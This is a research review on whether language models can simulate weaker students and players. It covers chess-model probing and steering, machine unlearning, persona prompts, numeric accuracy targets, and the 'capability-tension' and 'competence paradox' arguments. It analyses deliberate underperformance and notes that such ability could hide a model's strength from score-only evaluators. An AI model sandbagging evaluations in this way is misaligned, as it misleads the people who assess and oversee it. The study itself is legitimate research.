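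A stricter test required the error to also match the real one in type, step and cause. For example, a student who expands 3(*n* − 4) as 3*n* − 4 has failed to multiply the second term by 3. On this test, HACHIMI-II reproduced 31.5% of the real errors on Eedi and 56.5% on Khan Academy, compared with 17.2% and 11.0% for the best role-playing method.

These figures count only the real errors that HACHIMI-II reproduced, not those it invented. The combined scores that Jiang and colleagues report imply that only about 37% of its errors on Eedi and 25% on Khan Academy matched a real one. GPT-5.4 classified the errors, and it agreed only moderately well with human annotators on type, step and cause (kappas between 0.60 and 0.69). The annotators agreed with each other only slightly better.

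A simulator can agree with real students more often overall while imitating their mistakes less well. When Jiang and colleagues removed the step that predicts the student's state of mind, the kappa for whether replies were correct, incorrect or neither rose from 0.66 to 0.74 on Eedi, but the system reproduced only 9.9% of the real errors. Most student replies contained no error, so a simulator that rarely erred agreed with them more often.

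### Whether the weaker player knows less

A chess model that plays like a beginner may no longer represent what matters on the board, or it may represent it and still choose a bad move. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) tested these explanations on Maia-2. This model has 11 rating settings, from below 1,100 to 2,000 and above, so the researchers could change the setting while keeping the position and the model's weights fixed.

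The researchers collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 made a serious mistake at its lowest skill setting but found the best move at higher ones. A mistake counted as serious if it lowered the player's chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points. The researchers also defined 172 simple facts about a position, such as whether an opponent's piece on a given square has more attackers than defenders.

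The researchers trained *linear probes* to find out whether Maia-2 represents these facts. A probe predicts whether a fact is true from a weighted sum of the numbers that the model computes internally. If this sum is enough to predict the fact, the model's own computation has already mostly extracted it. The fact was true in half of the test positions, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time.

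The probes were about 96% accurate, and this varied little across rating settings. Probes trained at the highest setting were still about 93% accurate at the lowest, so the model represents the facts similarly at both. Maia-2's weaker moves therefore do not come from a loss of this information.

Jiao and colleagues then tried to get strong moves from the model at its weak settings. They retrained only the final layer, which turns the model's internal states into moves, and did this separately for 71 of the facts. At the lowest settings, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. It still reached 80.0% when they trained the layer only on internal states from the highest setting.

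This result is less decisive than it looks, because the selection of positions revealed part of the answer. The researchers trained and tested each new layer on positions where one particular fact mattered and the best move dealt with it. For example, if the fact is that an opponent's piece on e5 lacks defenders, the best move captures on e5, and the new layer can learn to favour captures there. As might be expected, the layers did badly on positions where other facts mattered, and on average they were worse than the original layer at all but the lowest settings.

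A less intrusive test gave a smaller improvement. Jiao and colleagues strengthened internal features associated with the relevant fact, without retraining the model, and the share of best moves at the lowest settings rose to 42.7%. Strengthening random features raised it only to 16.3%. The researchers still had to choose the relevant fact, but the result shows that the model retains useful information at the weak settings.

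The probes cover only facts visible on the current board, so Maia-2 might lose some ability to plan several moves ahead at low settings without the study detecting it. The study also does not show that large language models work this way when they imitate a weak student. It does show that weak play is poor evidence of missing knowledge. This matters because, as Jiao and colleagues note, researchers have also fine-tuned language models to imitate weaker models.

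Two years earlier, Karvonen had changed a chess model's strength by editing its internal numbers. He trained a small language model on the text of 16 million Lichess games, without giving it the rules or the players' ratings. A probe trained on the model's internal numbers could nevertheless classify players as rated below 1,550 or above 2,050 with about 90% accuracy. The model had learned to estimate players' strength because this helps to predict their moves.

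Karvonen averaged the model's activations over 2,000 games by strong players and subtracted the average over 2,000 games by weak players. Subtracting this difference from the model's activations during play cut its win rate against the lowest level of Stockfish from 69.6% to 11.9%, a loss of about 500 Elo points if there were no draws. Adding the difference raised the win rate only to 72.3%.

The addition helped much more when games started from positions reached by 20 random moves, raising the model's win rate from 16.7% to 43.2%. One explanation Karvonen offers is that the random opening looked like weak play, so the model predicted weak moves for the rest of the game. A model trained to imitate may therefore underperform without being told to if the earlier text looks incompetent.

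A larger subtraction should weaken the model more, until it starts making illegal moves. But Karvonen did not match sizes of the subtraction to ratings, so the experiment shows control over the direction of the change but not the ability to hit a target.

Another approach is *machine unlearning*, in which developers train a model to behave as though it had never seen certain material. In *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models*, Song, Guo and Lin (2026) wanted a simulated beginner for human students to teach. They argue that a model merely prompted to act as a beginner tends to slip back into expert explanations because it still has the knowledge.

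One study used 2,074 multiple-choice questions about the programming language Python, some from websites and some written by ChatGPT. For 16 common topics, the researchers trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, to prefer plausible wrong answers on some of the questions. They then tested it on 730 other questions about the same topics. The original model got about 85% right. Accuracy fell to about 75% after this training on 10% of the questions on these topics, and to below 50% after training on 40% or more.

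A developer who wanted a model that scores 60% could therefore measure its accuracy after different amounts of unlearning and choose an intermediate amount. The developer, rather than the model, would be hitting the target, and would have to produce a new version of the model for each level.

It is also unclear how much the model forgot. Song and colleagues restored part of its accuracy by retraining it on the right answers or on explanations from another model that acted as a coach, but it never fully recovered. The incomplete recovery is consistent with partial forgetting, but the unlearning procedure rewarded wrong answers, so the model may also have learned to avoid right answers it could still identify. A score a little under 50% can't settle this, because it is above the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions.

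Song and colleagues write in their abstract that unlearning produced more novice-like answers than prompting did. But their results compare the unlearned model only with the original and retrained versions, and they leave a comparison with prompting to future work. They also had no answers from real beginners to compare with the model's mistakes.

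## Whether stronger models land closer to the requested level

Developers who lack records of weaker test-takers' mistakes to train on have to prompt a general model instead. General models keep getting stronger, and researchers disagree about whether this moves simulated test-takers closer to the requested level or further from it.

### Early signs of too much accuracy

Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, had OpenAI models play the participants in four well-known experiments. In one, many people estimate the same quantity and their errors tend to cancel out. The simulated participants had only a title and a surname. When newer models such as ChatGPT and GPT-4 played them, most gave exactly correct answers to obscure questions, such as the melting point of aluminium (660°C). Aher and colleagues call this *hyper-accuracy distortion*.

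They also asked GPT-4 for a story about a five-year-old who wonders how long it would take to travel to the moon. In the story, the girl divides 238,900 miles by 60 miles an hour, gets 3,982 hours, and converts this to 166 days.

The older models did not seem to have this problem, and Aher and colleagues suspect that training models to be more truthful may cause it. If so, a model could get worse at playing ordinary people without getting larger.

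In the other three experiments, larger models imitated people more faithfully. One of these tested people's tendency to judge confusing but correct sentences, such as "The old man the boat", to be ungrammatical. The largest model reproduced the human results, so it could imitate at least one kind of error better than smaller models could.

*Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a contrary result from 2024. Benedetto and colleagues told GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to answer science questions as students of different abilities, and scored how consistently accuracy rose with the requested ability. GPT-4 scored 0.74, below GPT-3.5's 0.86, although it was better at reasoning.

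This score measures monotonicity, so it doesn't show which model came closer to the requested level. It can also penalise a strong model for small fluctuations. If a model scores between 95% and 97% at every requested level, a few more right or wrong answers can put two levels in the wrong order.

### Simulated fifth-graders

Balog and Bakken claim most directly that stronger models are worse at hitting the requested level. They gave six models the fifth-grader prompt and 750 reading questions about 156 Norwegian texts. Each simulated pupil answered the same questions as one of 1,198 real pupils, who averaged 68.7%.

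The table shows the models' scores with that prompt and their distance from the pupils' average. The last two columns show that distance when the researchers also limited what the model could remember.

| | Score as a fifth-grader | Distance from pupils (points) | With four remembered facts | With two facts per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.8% | 27.1 | 9.6 | 22.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.4% | 28.7 | 12.9 | 27.1 |
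| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 97.2% | 28.5 | 3.1 | 23.8 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 98.5% | 29.8 | 9.1 | 28.1 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 95.6% | 26.9 | 12.4 | 23.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.6% | 27.9 | 3.7 | 23.8 |

With the prompt alone, every model missed the requested accuracy by 27 to 30 points. GPT-5.4 missed by 1.6 points more than GPT-4o-mini, and Gemini-3.7-Flash by 1.3 points more than Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite. Balog and Bakken conclude from this that more capable models simulate pupils less faithfully.

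The differences between models are tiny compared with how far they missed the target. To match the pupils, a model had to get 31.3% of the questions wrong. GPT-4o-mini got 4.2% wrong and GPT-5.4 got 2.6% wrong, so both made fewer than a seventh of the mistakes needed.

The differences could also be due to the choice of questions. If we treat two models' answers to the 750 questions as independent, the margin of error is about 1.8 points for the OpenAI pair and 1.5 for the Gemini pair, and each difference is slightly smaller than its margin. The pattern may still be real, because both differences are in the same direction and a question-by-question comparison would probably narrow the margins. The scores hardly varied across three repeated runs, but those runs used the same questions, so they can't show how the models would do on others.

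A more serious problem is that Balog and Bakken don't report how the models scored without the persona. If GPT-5.4 would have scored 97.4% anyway, the persona had no effect, and the table only shows that GPT-5.4 reads slightly better than GPT-4o-mini. It seems likely that the persona had little or no effect, since the reader personas in *KnowledgeGain* lowered a model's score by only 1.4 points. To show that strong models are worse at pretending, the researchers would need evidence that the persona lowers their scores less than it lowers weaker models' scores.

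The prompt is also vague, since a model could satisfy the line that the pupil "may not always answer correctly" by making one mistake in fifty. Translating the prompt into Norwegian made almost no difference for the two models that Balog and Bakken tested this way.

They also point out that the stronger models' scores were distributed less like the pupils' scores. The Jensen-Shannon divergence was 0.732 for GPT-5.4 and 0.646 for GPT-4o-mini. But even random guessing has a lower divergence than every model, and any model's divergence will rise as its scores approach 100% and bunch together.

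### Limiting what the model can remember

Balog and Bakken then built a simulator that restricts the model's information, based on research into how much children can hold in mind while they read. The model first reads the text and writes down at most four facts that it expects to need. The program then deletes the text, and the model answers every question from those facts alone.

In the other version, the model sees the question first and then picks two facts to answer it, like a pupil who scans the text for the answer. Balog and Bakken based both limits on estimates of human working memory and did not tune them to the pupils' scores.

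The four-fact version brought Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite within 3.1 points of the pupils. The two halves of the real pupil group differed from each other by 2.6 points, so the model came about as close as another group of children would. The scanning version barely reduced the misses, presumably because two facts chosen for a particular question usually include the answer.

The lower scores came mainly from having fewer facts, rather than from which facts the model kept. When Balog and Bakken had two models write down 12 facts and then kept four at random, Llama missed the target by 0.4 points and Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite by 3.0.

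The stronger models did worse here by a wider margin. Gemini-3.7-Flash missed the requested level by 6 points more than Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, and GPT-5.4 missed by 3.3 points more than GPT-4o-mini. These scores are well below the ceiling, so they are better evidence for Balog and Bakken's claim than the plain persona results. Mixtral doesn't fit the pattern. It had the lowest score as a fifth-grader but missed by 12.4 points with four facts.

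The comparison may also be unfair to the stronger models. Balog and Bakken tried other memory limits only on Llama and Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, and a limit of four facts worked about best for both. They report the size of each miss but not whether the score was too high or too low. If the stronger models scored too high, they may have chosen more useful facts or guessed better from them, and a limit of two or three facts might have corrected this.

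The simulator does not test whether a model can withhold information, because the program has already removed most of it. A developer can lower a strong model's score this way even if the model does not follow any instruction to do badly. But this only works when the answers are in text that the program can remove, so it would not take away a skill the model already has, such as subtracting fractions.

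The scanning version raised the correlation between question difficulty for the model and for pupils in every case, but the gains did not depend consistently on model strength. The correlation rose from 0.290 to 0.454 for Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, but only from 0.246 to 0.285 for Gemini-3.7-Flash. In the OpenAI pair, the stronger model, GPT-5.4, gained more, rising from 0.255 to 0.397, while GPT-4o-mini rose from 0.315 to 0.415. The small gain for Gemini-3.7-Flash may again be a ceiling effect, since a model that makes very few mistakes gives little information about which questions are hard for it.

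### Comparisons within one model family

A weak model can land close to a target without simulating anything. When Srivatsa and colleagues gave Mistral-7B an ordinary prompt, it already scored close to the average American pupil in mathematics because it was mediocre at the subject. Jiang and colleagues make the related point that a model asked to role-play tends to play one generic student, whose accuracy depends on the model and the prompt. A fair comparison between strong and weak models therefore has to measure how far each score moves from its baseline.

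*Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* tested 20 models, one of them both with and without reasoning, on 4,183 questions from the American medical licensing exam, a Cambridge English reading test, and the reading and mathematics parts of the SAT. Each model answered under an ordinary prompt and then under prompts to answer as a student of low, average and high proficiency.

Telling the models to answer as a weak student lowered accuracy by an average of 0.2 points across all models and tests. The table compares larger and smaller models from the same families by their average scores on the four tests. The last column gives the correlation between the difficulties each model predicted for students and the actual difficulties.

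| | Smaller model: baseline → weak student | Larger model: baseline → weak student | Difficulty correlation: smaller, larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o | 84.8% → 84.4% | 90.8% → 90.8% | 0.31, 0.40 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1 | 92.0% → 90.5% | 90.2% → 91.2% | 0.40, 0.44 |
| Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B | 43.4% → 43.0% | 49.3% → 47.2% | 0.04, 0.10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-32B | 78.8% → 79.0% | 85.9% → 86.8% | 0.24, 0.35 |
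| Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B | 85.2% → 85.6% | 90.0% → 90.8% | 0.26, 0.31 |

In four of the five pairs, the smaller model's score fell more or rose less than the larger one's. Llama 2 was the exception. This slightly supports the capability-tension hypothesis, but the differences are between 0.3 and 2.6 points, and the largest drop for any model was only 2 points. None of the models recognisably imitated a weak student.

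No model in the study changed its score when told to underperform, including the weakest, Llama-2-7B. The researchers say highly capable models are too strong to fail and cannot ignore the answers they know. That can hardly explain the result for Llama-2-7B, which got fewer than half of the questions right at baseline. Because every model ignored the instruction, the study provides little evidence about whether stronger models find it harder to comply.

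Predicting which questions students find difficult is a separate skill, and the larger model did this better in all five pairs. Newer models were not consistently better, since GPT-5's predictions had a correlation of 0.34, compared with 0.44 for GPT-4.1. The larger models were somewhat better at predicting which questions a weak student would miss, but they did not use this information when told to answer as that student.

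GPT-5's difficulty ratings were also the best at predicting its own mistakes. When a question it got right was paired with one it got wrong, it had rated the one it got wrong as harder 67% of the time. The average for all models was 56%, and guessing would give 50%. A model with more predictive ratings is better placed to fail the questions it rates as hardest, although even GPT-5's ratings are a weak guide.

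Research on other kinds of simulation is also divided. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (2026) reports that more capable models tend to predict people's behaviour and circumstances better, and that knowledge mattered more than skill at programming or formal reasoning. In *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026), however, GPT-4.1-Nano simulated users better than the larger GPT-4.1, and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite did better than Gemini-2.5-Flash. Neither result involves a target accuracy, so they are only indirectly relevant to test scores.

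Acquaye and colleagues used language models to simulate mathematics students and found that larger and more accurate models were not necessarily better at predicting which questions real students find hard. Llama-3.3-70B got 92% of the questions right but was a relatively poor simulator, and the correlations for Qwen2.5-32B were between 0.51 and 0.62. Acquaye and colleagues suggest that models that struggle with the questions may reproduce students' difficulties better. This would be an advantage for testing exam questions, but it comes from the model's own mistakes and not from better control over its score.

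### When the instruction is explicit

Balog and Bakken also ran a control with a target score. They told two models to act as a below-average reader who answers with "roughly 65–70% accuracy" and makes realistic mistakes on the harder questions. The actual average, 68.7%, fell within this range.

The request had no effect on Llama-3.3-70B, which still missed the pupils' average by 27.7 points. Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite's miss fell from 28.5 points to 7.3. It had scored slightly higher than Llama when playing an ordinary fifth-grader, so being better at the test did not stop it from doing worse on request. Balog and Bakken did not give this prompt to GPT-5.4 or Gemini-3.7-Flash, the two models that provide most of the evidence for their claim about capability.

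Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite missed its target by 7.3 points, which is much closer than any of the large models came when Gan and colleagues asked them for a percentage. This may be because Balog and Bakken also told the model to make its mistakes on the harder questions. It therefore didn't need to make errors at random at a set rate, which models do badly. But Balog and Bakken tested only one target, so their result doesn't show whether the model would also have followed a request for 40% or 80%.

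In Gan and colleagues' results, stronger models came slightly closer to the requested accuracy on average. Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the small Qwen3.5-4B were each asked to score 80%, 60% and 40%. Claude and Gemini missed by an average of about 25 percentage points, and Qwen by about 30.

The average doesn't show how results differed by target. Qwen was closer at 80% and 60%, but only because its baseline was lower, while the large models were closer at 40%. So the large models responded more to the requested level, but they didn't match it accurately at any of the three targets.

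Zhou and colleagues tested more detailed instructions on eight model configurations. They used 15 fraction-subtraction questions that 536 middle-school students had answered. The questions involve five skills, such as borrowing from a whole number. A student may have or lack each skill, which gives 32 possible profiles. The prompt described a student's profile in words, and the model answered all 15 questions in one reply.

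For comparison, the researchers also asked each model to predict a typical student's answers without giving it a profile. The next table shows the target error for the whole simulated class under both prompts, with profiles drawn in the proportions estimated for the real students. The last column shows the root-mean-square error between the models' scores and the expected score for each profile.

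| | Typical student (points) | Skill profiles (points) | Error per profile (questions out of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with reasoning | +23 | +2 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash, with reasoning | +44 | +5 | 1.7 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash, without reasoning | +27 | +4 | 1.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, with reasoning | +45 | +20 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, without reasoning | +16 | −2 | 1.6 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | +3 | −7 | 2.9 |
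| Qwen 3.5 27B | −10 | −13 | 3.5 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | −20 | −28 | 5.5 |

Stronger models appeared to land further from the requested level under the vague prompt, but closer to it when the prompt listed the student's skills. Under the vague prompt, Gemini 3.0 Flash with reasoning scored 44 points too high, while Qwen 3.5 122B was almost exactly right. With the skills listed, the same Gemini configuration missed by only 5 points, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest error per profile of all eight configurations.

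Qwen and Mistral scored too low, but this does not show that weaker models are worse at pretending, because the questions were too hard for at least one of them. Even when the profile gave the student all five skills, Qwen 3.5 27B only reached about the level of the average real student, so it could not have imitated the best students however well it followed the prompt.

A better comparison is between models that can do the questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro came slightly closer to the target than Gemini 3.0 Flash with reasoning, but only by 3 points for the class and 0.2 questions per profile. That difference, on a single 15-question test, is weak evidence that the stronger model has better control. The result does show that a strong model can score close to a weaker student's level when the prompt says what the student can't do. Similarly, in Apartsin and colleagues' experiment, Claude suppressed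 missing skills more fully than GPT-4o did.

Reasoning moved the average score of DeepSeek's simulated class from 2 points below the real students' average to 20 points above it, but made little difference to the average for Gemini 3.0 Flash. It also helped both models reproduce which questions students found harder. With skill profiles, the rank correlation between simulated and real question difficulties rose from 0.69 to 0.90 for Gemini and from 0.45 to 0.75 for DeepSeek.

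### Keeping up a misconception in conversation

A student who lacks a skill may also follow a particular wrong method. *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska, 2026) studies simulated pupils who must follow such a method while a teacher questions them. One pupil, Raphael, always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger one in each column, so he thinks 325 − 74 is 351. If the teacher asks what is left after taking 30 apples from 325, he should say 315. If the simulated Raphael gives the correct answer, 295, it has shown competence leakage.

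The study began with 130 conversations between teachers and simulated pupils, each with at least one departure from the pupil's profile. In the two scenarios that ran on GPT-5.3-chat, more than half of the departures involved knowledge or reasoning that the pupil should have lacked. In another 11% to 12%, the pupil noticed an error or learned something when the profile ruled this out.

Xu and colleagues then took cases in which GPT-5.3-chat had leaked and gave the teacher's question to five configurations: GPT-4o, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.3-chat, and GPT-5.5 with and without reasoning. They report that more capable models generally leaked less. Balog and Bakken found the opposite, and the prompts are a likely reason. Raphael's profile sets out exactly how he subtracts, so a model has to calculate carefully to get his wrong answers, and skill at following detailed instructions should help.

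The evidence has several weaknesses. GPT-5.3-chat had already failed on every case, so its results can't be compared fairly with the other models'. The paper's text gives exact rates only for GPT-5.3-chat, so the size of the advantage is unclear. GPT-5.5 was one of the four models that judged the answers, including its own. When people reviewed about 200 of the answers on which at least three judges had agreed, they accepted 81% of the judgments.

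The results also suggest that testing simulated pupils on separate questions may make them look more convincing than they are. GPT-5.3-chat broke the profile 61.7% of the time when it received only the teacher's question about subtraction, and 90.0% of the time when the system prompt included the earlier conversation. In the science scenario, where a pupil identifies a mystery powder, the rate rose from 21.6% to 47.1%.

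High reasoning effort made GPT-5.5 slightly less likely to break character as a weak pupil when questions were asked separately, but more likely when the earlier conversation was included. Both results come from the same model, so differences in size and training can't explain them. A stronger model may therefore be better at following a weak pupil's rules, even though extra reasoning makes the same model more likely to break them in conversation.

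## The argument that capability and simulated incompetence are in tension

Balog and Bakken found that stronger models simulated pupils less faithfully, while Xu and colleagues found that more capable models generally broke character less often. Whether these results conflict depends on what the capability-tension hypothesis claims.

The strong form of the argument is that greater capability itself reduces a model's ability to simulate incompetence. On this view, if a developer could make a model more capable without changing anything else, such as the chat training, prompt or test, its accuracy would be further from the requested level.

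The weak form of the argument is that capable models told to act as weak students still answer about as well as they can unless something constrains them, such as a list of missing skills or a limit on what they can remember. It does not include the claim that this problem grows as models improve.

The rival view is that simulating a weaker agent is a skill that improves with capability. To answer as a pupil who adds fractions by adding the numerators and adding the denominators, a model must identify where the pupil would use that method, apply it, and leave the result uncorrected. A more capable model should perform each of these steps more reliably.

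The strong form contradicts the rival view, but the weak form is compatible with either. A more capable model may perform well by default and still be better than a less capable one at simulating incompetence when told to.

| | Numeric target | Persona | Item-level match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong form | Target error grows with capability, even when the model has a workable method for hitting the number | Target error grows with capability, however detailed the description | Falls with capability |
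| Weak form | Scores well above the target unless the prompt supplies a method | Scores near baseline for a vague persona, near the target for a detailed one | Poor unless the prompt or training specifies the student's errors |
| Rival view | Target error shrinks with capability | Target error shrinks with capability if the description is specific | Rises with capability |

A single model that scores 97% while playing a weak student is consistent with the weak form of the argument, but it is no evidence for the strong form, which requires a trend across models. Numeric targets are the least clean test because a model can miss them by misjudging its baseline or randomising badly, and neither error has much to do with imitating someone. The weak form also predicts that models that miss the target will score too high, so it does not explain why Claude and Gemini scored far below a 40% target.

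### Suppressing knowledge or playing a character

Early support for the rival view came from a study of simulated children. In *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2024) prompted GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 to play 1,296 children aged one to six and gave them false-belief tasks. In one kind of task, a person puts an object somewhere, somebody else moves it while the person is away, and the child must say where the person will look. Young children tend to name the place where the object really is. Both models answered correctly more often and used more complex language when the simulated child was older. This shows that the models put the ages in the right order, but not that a simulated three-year-old succeeds as often as a real one.

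*Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) calls the word "downplay" in that title a shortcut. It argues that a language model can produce characters with various abilities, including the assistant that ChatGPT users normally meet, and is not a clever person hiding its abilities. On this account, playing a weak character requires no suppression, so extra knowledge need not make it harder. Jiang and colleagues take the opposite view, that asking a model to act as a weak student means asking it to suppress what it knows.

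Karvonen's chess model fits the idea of characters quite well, since it seems to have played worse when the opening looked like a weak player's. But that model had learned only to continue games, whereas developers train a chat model at length to be one character, a helpful and correct assistant, and it may not leave that character easily.

### The competence paradox

*Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a *competence paradox*, which later papers on simulated students often cite. It arises when developers ask a broadly capable model to behave like a learner with partial knowledge. The model writes fluently, but its mistakes can look like an expert's slips rather than the stable, diagnosable misconceptions a teacher needs to see.

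Part of their explanation is that a model cannot "unknow" a method it has learned, so expert knowledge still shapes its reasoning when it plays a novice. They call this *prior-knowledge entanglement* and consider it irreducible. Another part is that developers train mainstream models to be capable, self-correcting and prosocial. If retained knowledge is the problem, greater capability could well make it worse, but developers could train away a habit of correcting mistakes. *StudentSim* describes the paradox as reasoning and helpfulness habits overriding the description of the student, which is closer to the training explanation.

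The argument from knowledge seems too strong, because it would also rule out things that happen. A teacher cannot unlearn fractions either, but can pretend not to understand them, and Yuan and colleagues themselves mention human experts who feign ignorance to get a student to explain. Jiao and colleagues found that Maia-2 also retains its measured chess knowledge when it plays weakly.

The best reply is that it is easy to fake one mistake but hard to fake a consistent set of them. Yuan and colleagues therefore require a simulator to apply a misconception wherever it is relevant. The mistakes must follow from what the simulated student lacks, and stay the same across rewordings of the question and as the conversation continues. Everywhere else, the simulator must perform at the student's assumed level, without expert shortcuts or random failures.

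Their remedy is a five-level *Epistemic State Specification*, in which developers declare what the simulated student knows and can use at a given moment, where its errors come from, and how this changes with teaching. The examples in the table apply their definitions, mostly to other researchers' simulators.

| Level | What the developers specify | Example |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | Nothing about the student's knowledge | "Answer as a weak student" |
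| E1 | A fixed set of skills or errors | A list of retained and missing skills |
| E2 | Knowledge that changes with an outside signal | A pupil who knows only what the class has covered so far |
| E3 | A stable misconception that produces the errors | Raphael, who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger |
| E4 | Knowledge and learning fitted to data from real students | A simulator trained on students' answers before and after teaching |

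A request to score 40% counts as E0. It specifies the exact score but not what the student doesn't know, so the remedy, which is aimed at personas and item-level match, offers little help with numeric targets.

The paradox supports the weak form of the hypothesis more than the strong one. Yuan and colleagues do not claim that each stronger model will simulate students worse, and their remedy depends on constraints working on capable models. They tested none of this, and they concede that prompts are fragile and that developers cannot see how commercial models work. Some later evidence supports the remedy. When Zhou and colleagues listed a student's skills (an E1 specification), Gemini 3.1 Pro came within 2 points of a real class.

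### The argument in premises

The case for the strong form needs three premises:

1. Target error measures the ability to simulate incompetence.
2. Stronger models have larger target errors.
3. Capability causes the larger errors, rather than training to be helpful, vague prompts or ceiling effects.

If all three hold, greater capability reduces a model's ability to simulate incompetence. The weak form of the argument requires only that capable models score too high when nothing constrains them.

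### Whether target error measures the right ability

Suppose a student gets 50 of 100 questions right and two models imitate that student. Model A scores exactly 50%, but it misses questions at random and gives wrong answers that no weak student would give. When asked to add 1/2 and 1/3, for example, the student answers 2/5 and Model A answers 7.

Model B correctly answers all 50 questions the student got right and gives the student's wrong answers to 40 of the other 50. It answers the last 10 correctly, so it scores 60%, ten points too high.

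Model A has the lower target error, at 0 points compared with 10 for Model B. But Model A's answers match the student's in being right or wrong on only about 50 of the 100 questions, a kappa of 0, while Model B's match on 90, a kappa of 0.8.

Model B is clearly the better student for a trainee teacher, because the trainee could work out from its answers what the student misunderstands. Its fault is also easier to fix. If a program randomly chose 10 of its 60 right answers and made them wrong, Model B would score 50% and still agree with the student on about 83 questions, for a kappa of 0.67. Model A has no equally simple fix, because its answers contain no information about the student's mistakes.

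If Model B simulates incompetence better, the premise is false as stated, because Model B has the larger target error. Evidence that strong models miss the target would then not show that they are bad at simulating weak students.

Someone who cares only about the total score could still prefer Model A. It would produce exactly the right score for a developer who wanted to hide a model's ability from an evaluator who looks only at scores. Preferring Model A on these grounds preserves the premise but makes the ability rather simple, since a script that spoils random answers has it too. To match the script, a model needs a good estimate of its baseline and a way to count or randomise. The hypothesis would then no longer be about imitating ignorance.

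When Balog and Bakken randomly changed some of Llama-3.3-70B's answers to wrong ones, the average score came within 0.1 points of the pupils' average, but the rank correlation with how hard the pupils found each question was only 0.065. The same model scored 23.8 points above the pupils' average when it scanned the text for two facts per question, but the correlation was 0.304.

A defender of the premise can reply by measuring target error separately for easy and hard questions. Balog and Bakken similarly sort the questions into six bands by how many pupils got them right, then average the gaps between simulated and real success rates across the bands. The spoiled answers are off by 13 points on this measure, although their overall error is almost zero, so the measure detects Model A's kind of failure.

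This is a good repair, and some of the evidence for the hypothesis remains after it. With four remembered facts, GPT-5.4 was off by 13.1 points on the banded measure, compared with 10.0 for GPT-4o-mini, and Gemini-3.7-Flash was off by 11.5, compared with 7.4 for Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite. The measure still does not check whether the wrong answers resemble a pupil's.

### Whether stronger models miss by more

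With vague personas, the premise that stronger models have larger target errors nearly follows from arithmetic. If a model ignores the request to hit a target accuracy *t*, it scores its baseline accuracy *b*, so its target error is *b* − *t*. Each extra point of baseline accuracy then adds a point of target error. This could explain all of the small trend that Balog and Bakken found with the plain fifth-grader prompt.

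To remove this effect, one can calculate what share of the requested drop a model achieves:

share = (*b* − *r*) / (*b* − *t*)

A share of 0 means the score did not move, 1 means it reached the target, and anything above 1 means it fell below the target. Suppose two models with baselines of 95% and 75% both score 75% when the target is 50%. Their target errors are equal, but the stronger model has made 44% of the requested drop and the weaker one has made none of it.

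In Gan and colleagues' experiment, the shares at a 40% target were 1.31 for Claude Opus 5, 1.47 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.01 for the small Qwen model. The large models overreacted and the small one hardly reacted at all. Neither result shows good control, but the large models' results are hard to describe as an inability to fail. At a 60% target, Claude's share was about zero, so the pattern depends on the target.

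The four-fact simulation is the best remaining evidence for the premise. But a stronger model may infer more from four facts because, as Balog and Bakken acknowledge, the model can still use its general knowledge of language and eliminate unlikely answers.

In the conversations that Xu and colleagues studied, knowledge beyond the pupil's profile made up 36.5% of the violations in the scenario run on GPT-4o, but 55.4% and 66.9% in the two run on the newer GPT-5.3-chat. This apparent trend may reflect the scenarios' different material, and shares of violations do not show how often each model broke character. When the researchers gave several models the same questions, more capable models generally did better. The premise therefore holds for some vague prompts and some memory limits but fails as a general rule.

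### Whether capability is the cause

Even where stronger models do miss the target by more, the cause may be something developers add along with capability, most obviously training to be a helpful assistant. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) reports that models trained as assistants make overly cooperative simulated users, whose messages are tidier than real people's. UserLM-8b, a small model the researchers trained to act as a user, stayed in its role better than assistant models did.

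*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) separates the effects of simulator size and training more directly. The researchers trained assistants in conversation with simulated users and then tested them with real people. Larger role-playing simulators did not produce better assistants, but larger simulators fine-tuned on real users' behaviour did. If capability made simulators worse, the larger fine-tuned ones should have produced worse assistants. However, the researchers measured how good the assistants became, not whether the simulated users made realistic mistakes.

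*Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* offers a cleaner test because it tested 85 models without any chat training, across a hundredfold range of training compute. As compute rose, the models became steadily better at predicting survey answers, choices in psychology experiments and changes in people's lives. In the psychology experiments, compute explained 97% of the variation in how well the models predicted.

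A defender of the strong form can reply that most of these tasks have no right answer for a model to suppress. On the tasks where people depart from the ideal choice, for instance through risk aversion, more compute did not bring the models closer to human behavior. This is a fair reply, and risk aversion is more like a student's mistakes than a political opinion is. But the strong form predicts that larger models get worse, and on the tasks where people depart from the ideal choice they only failed to improve.

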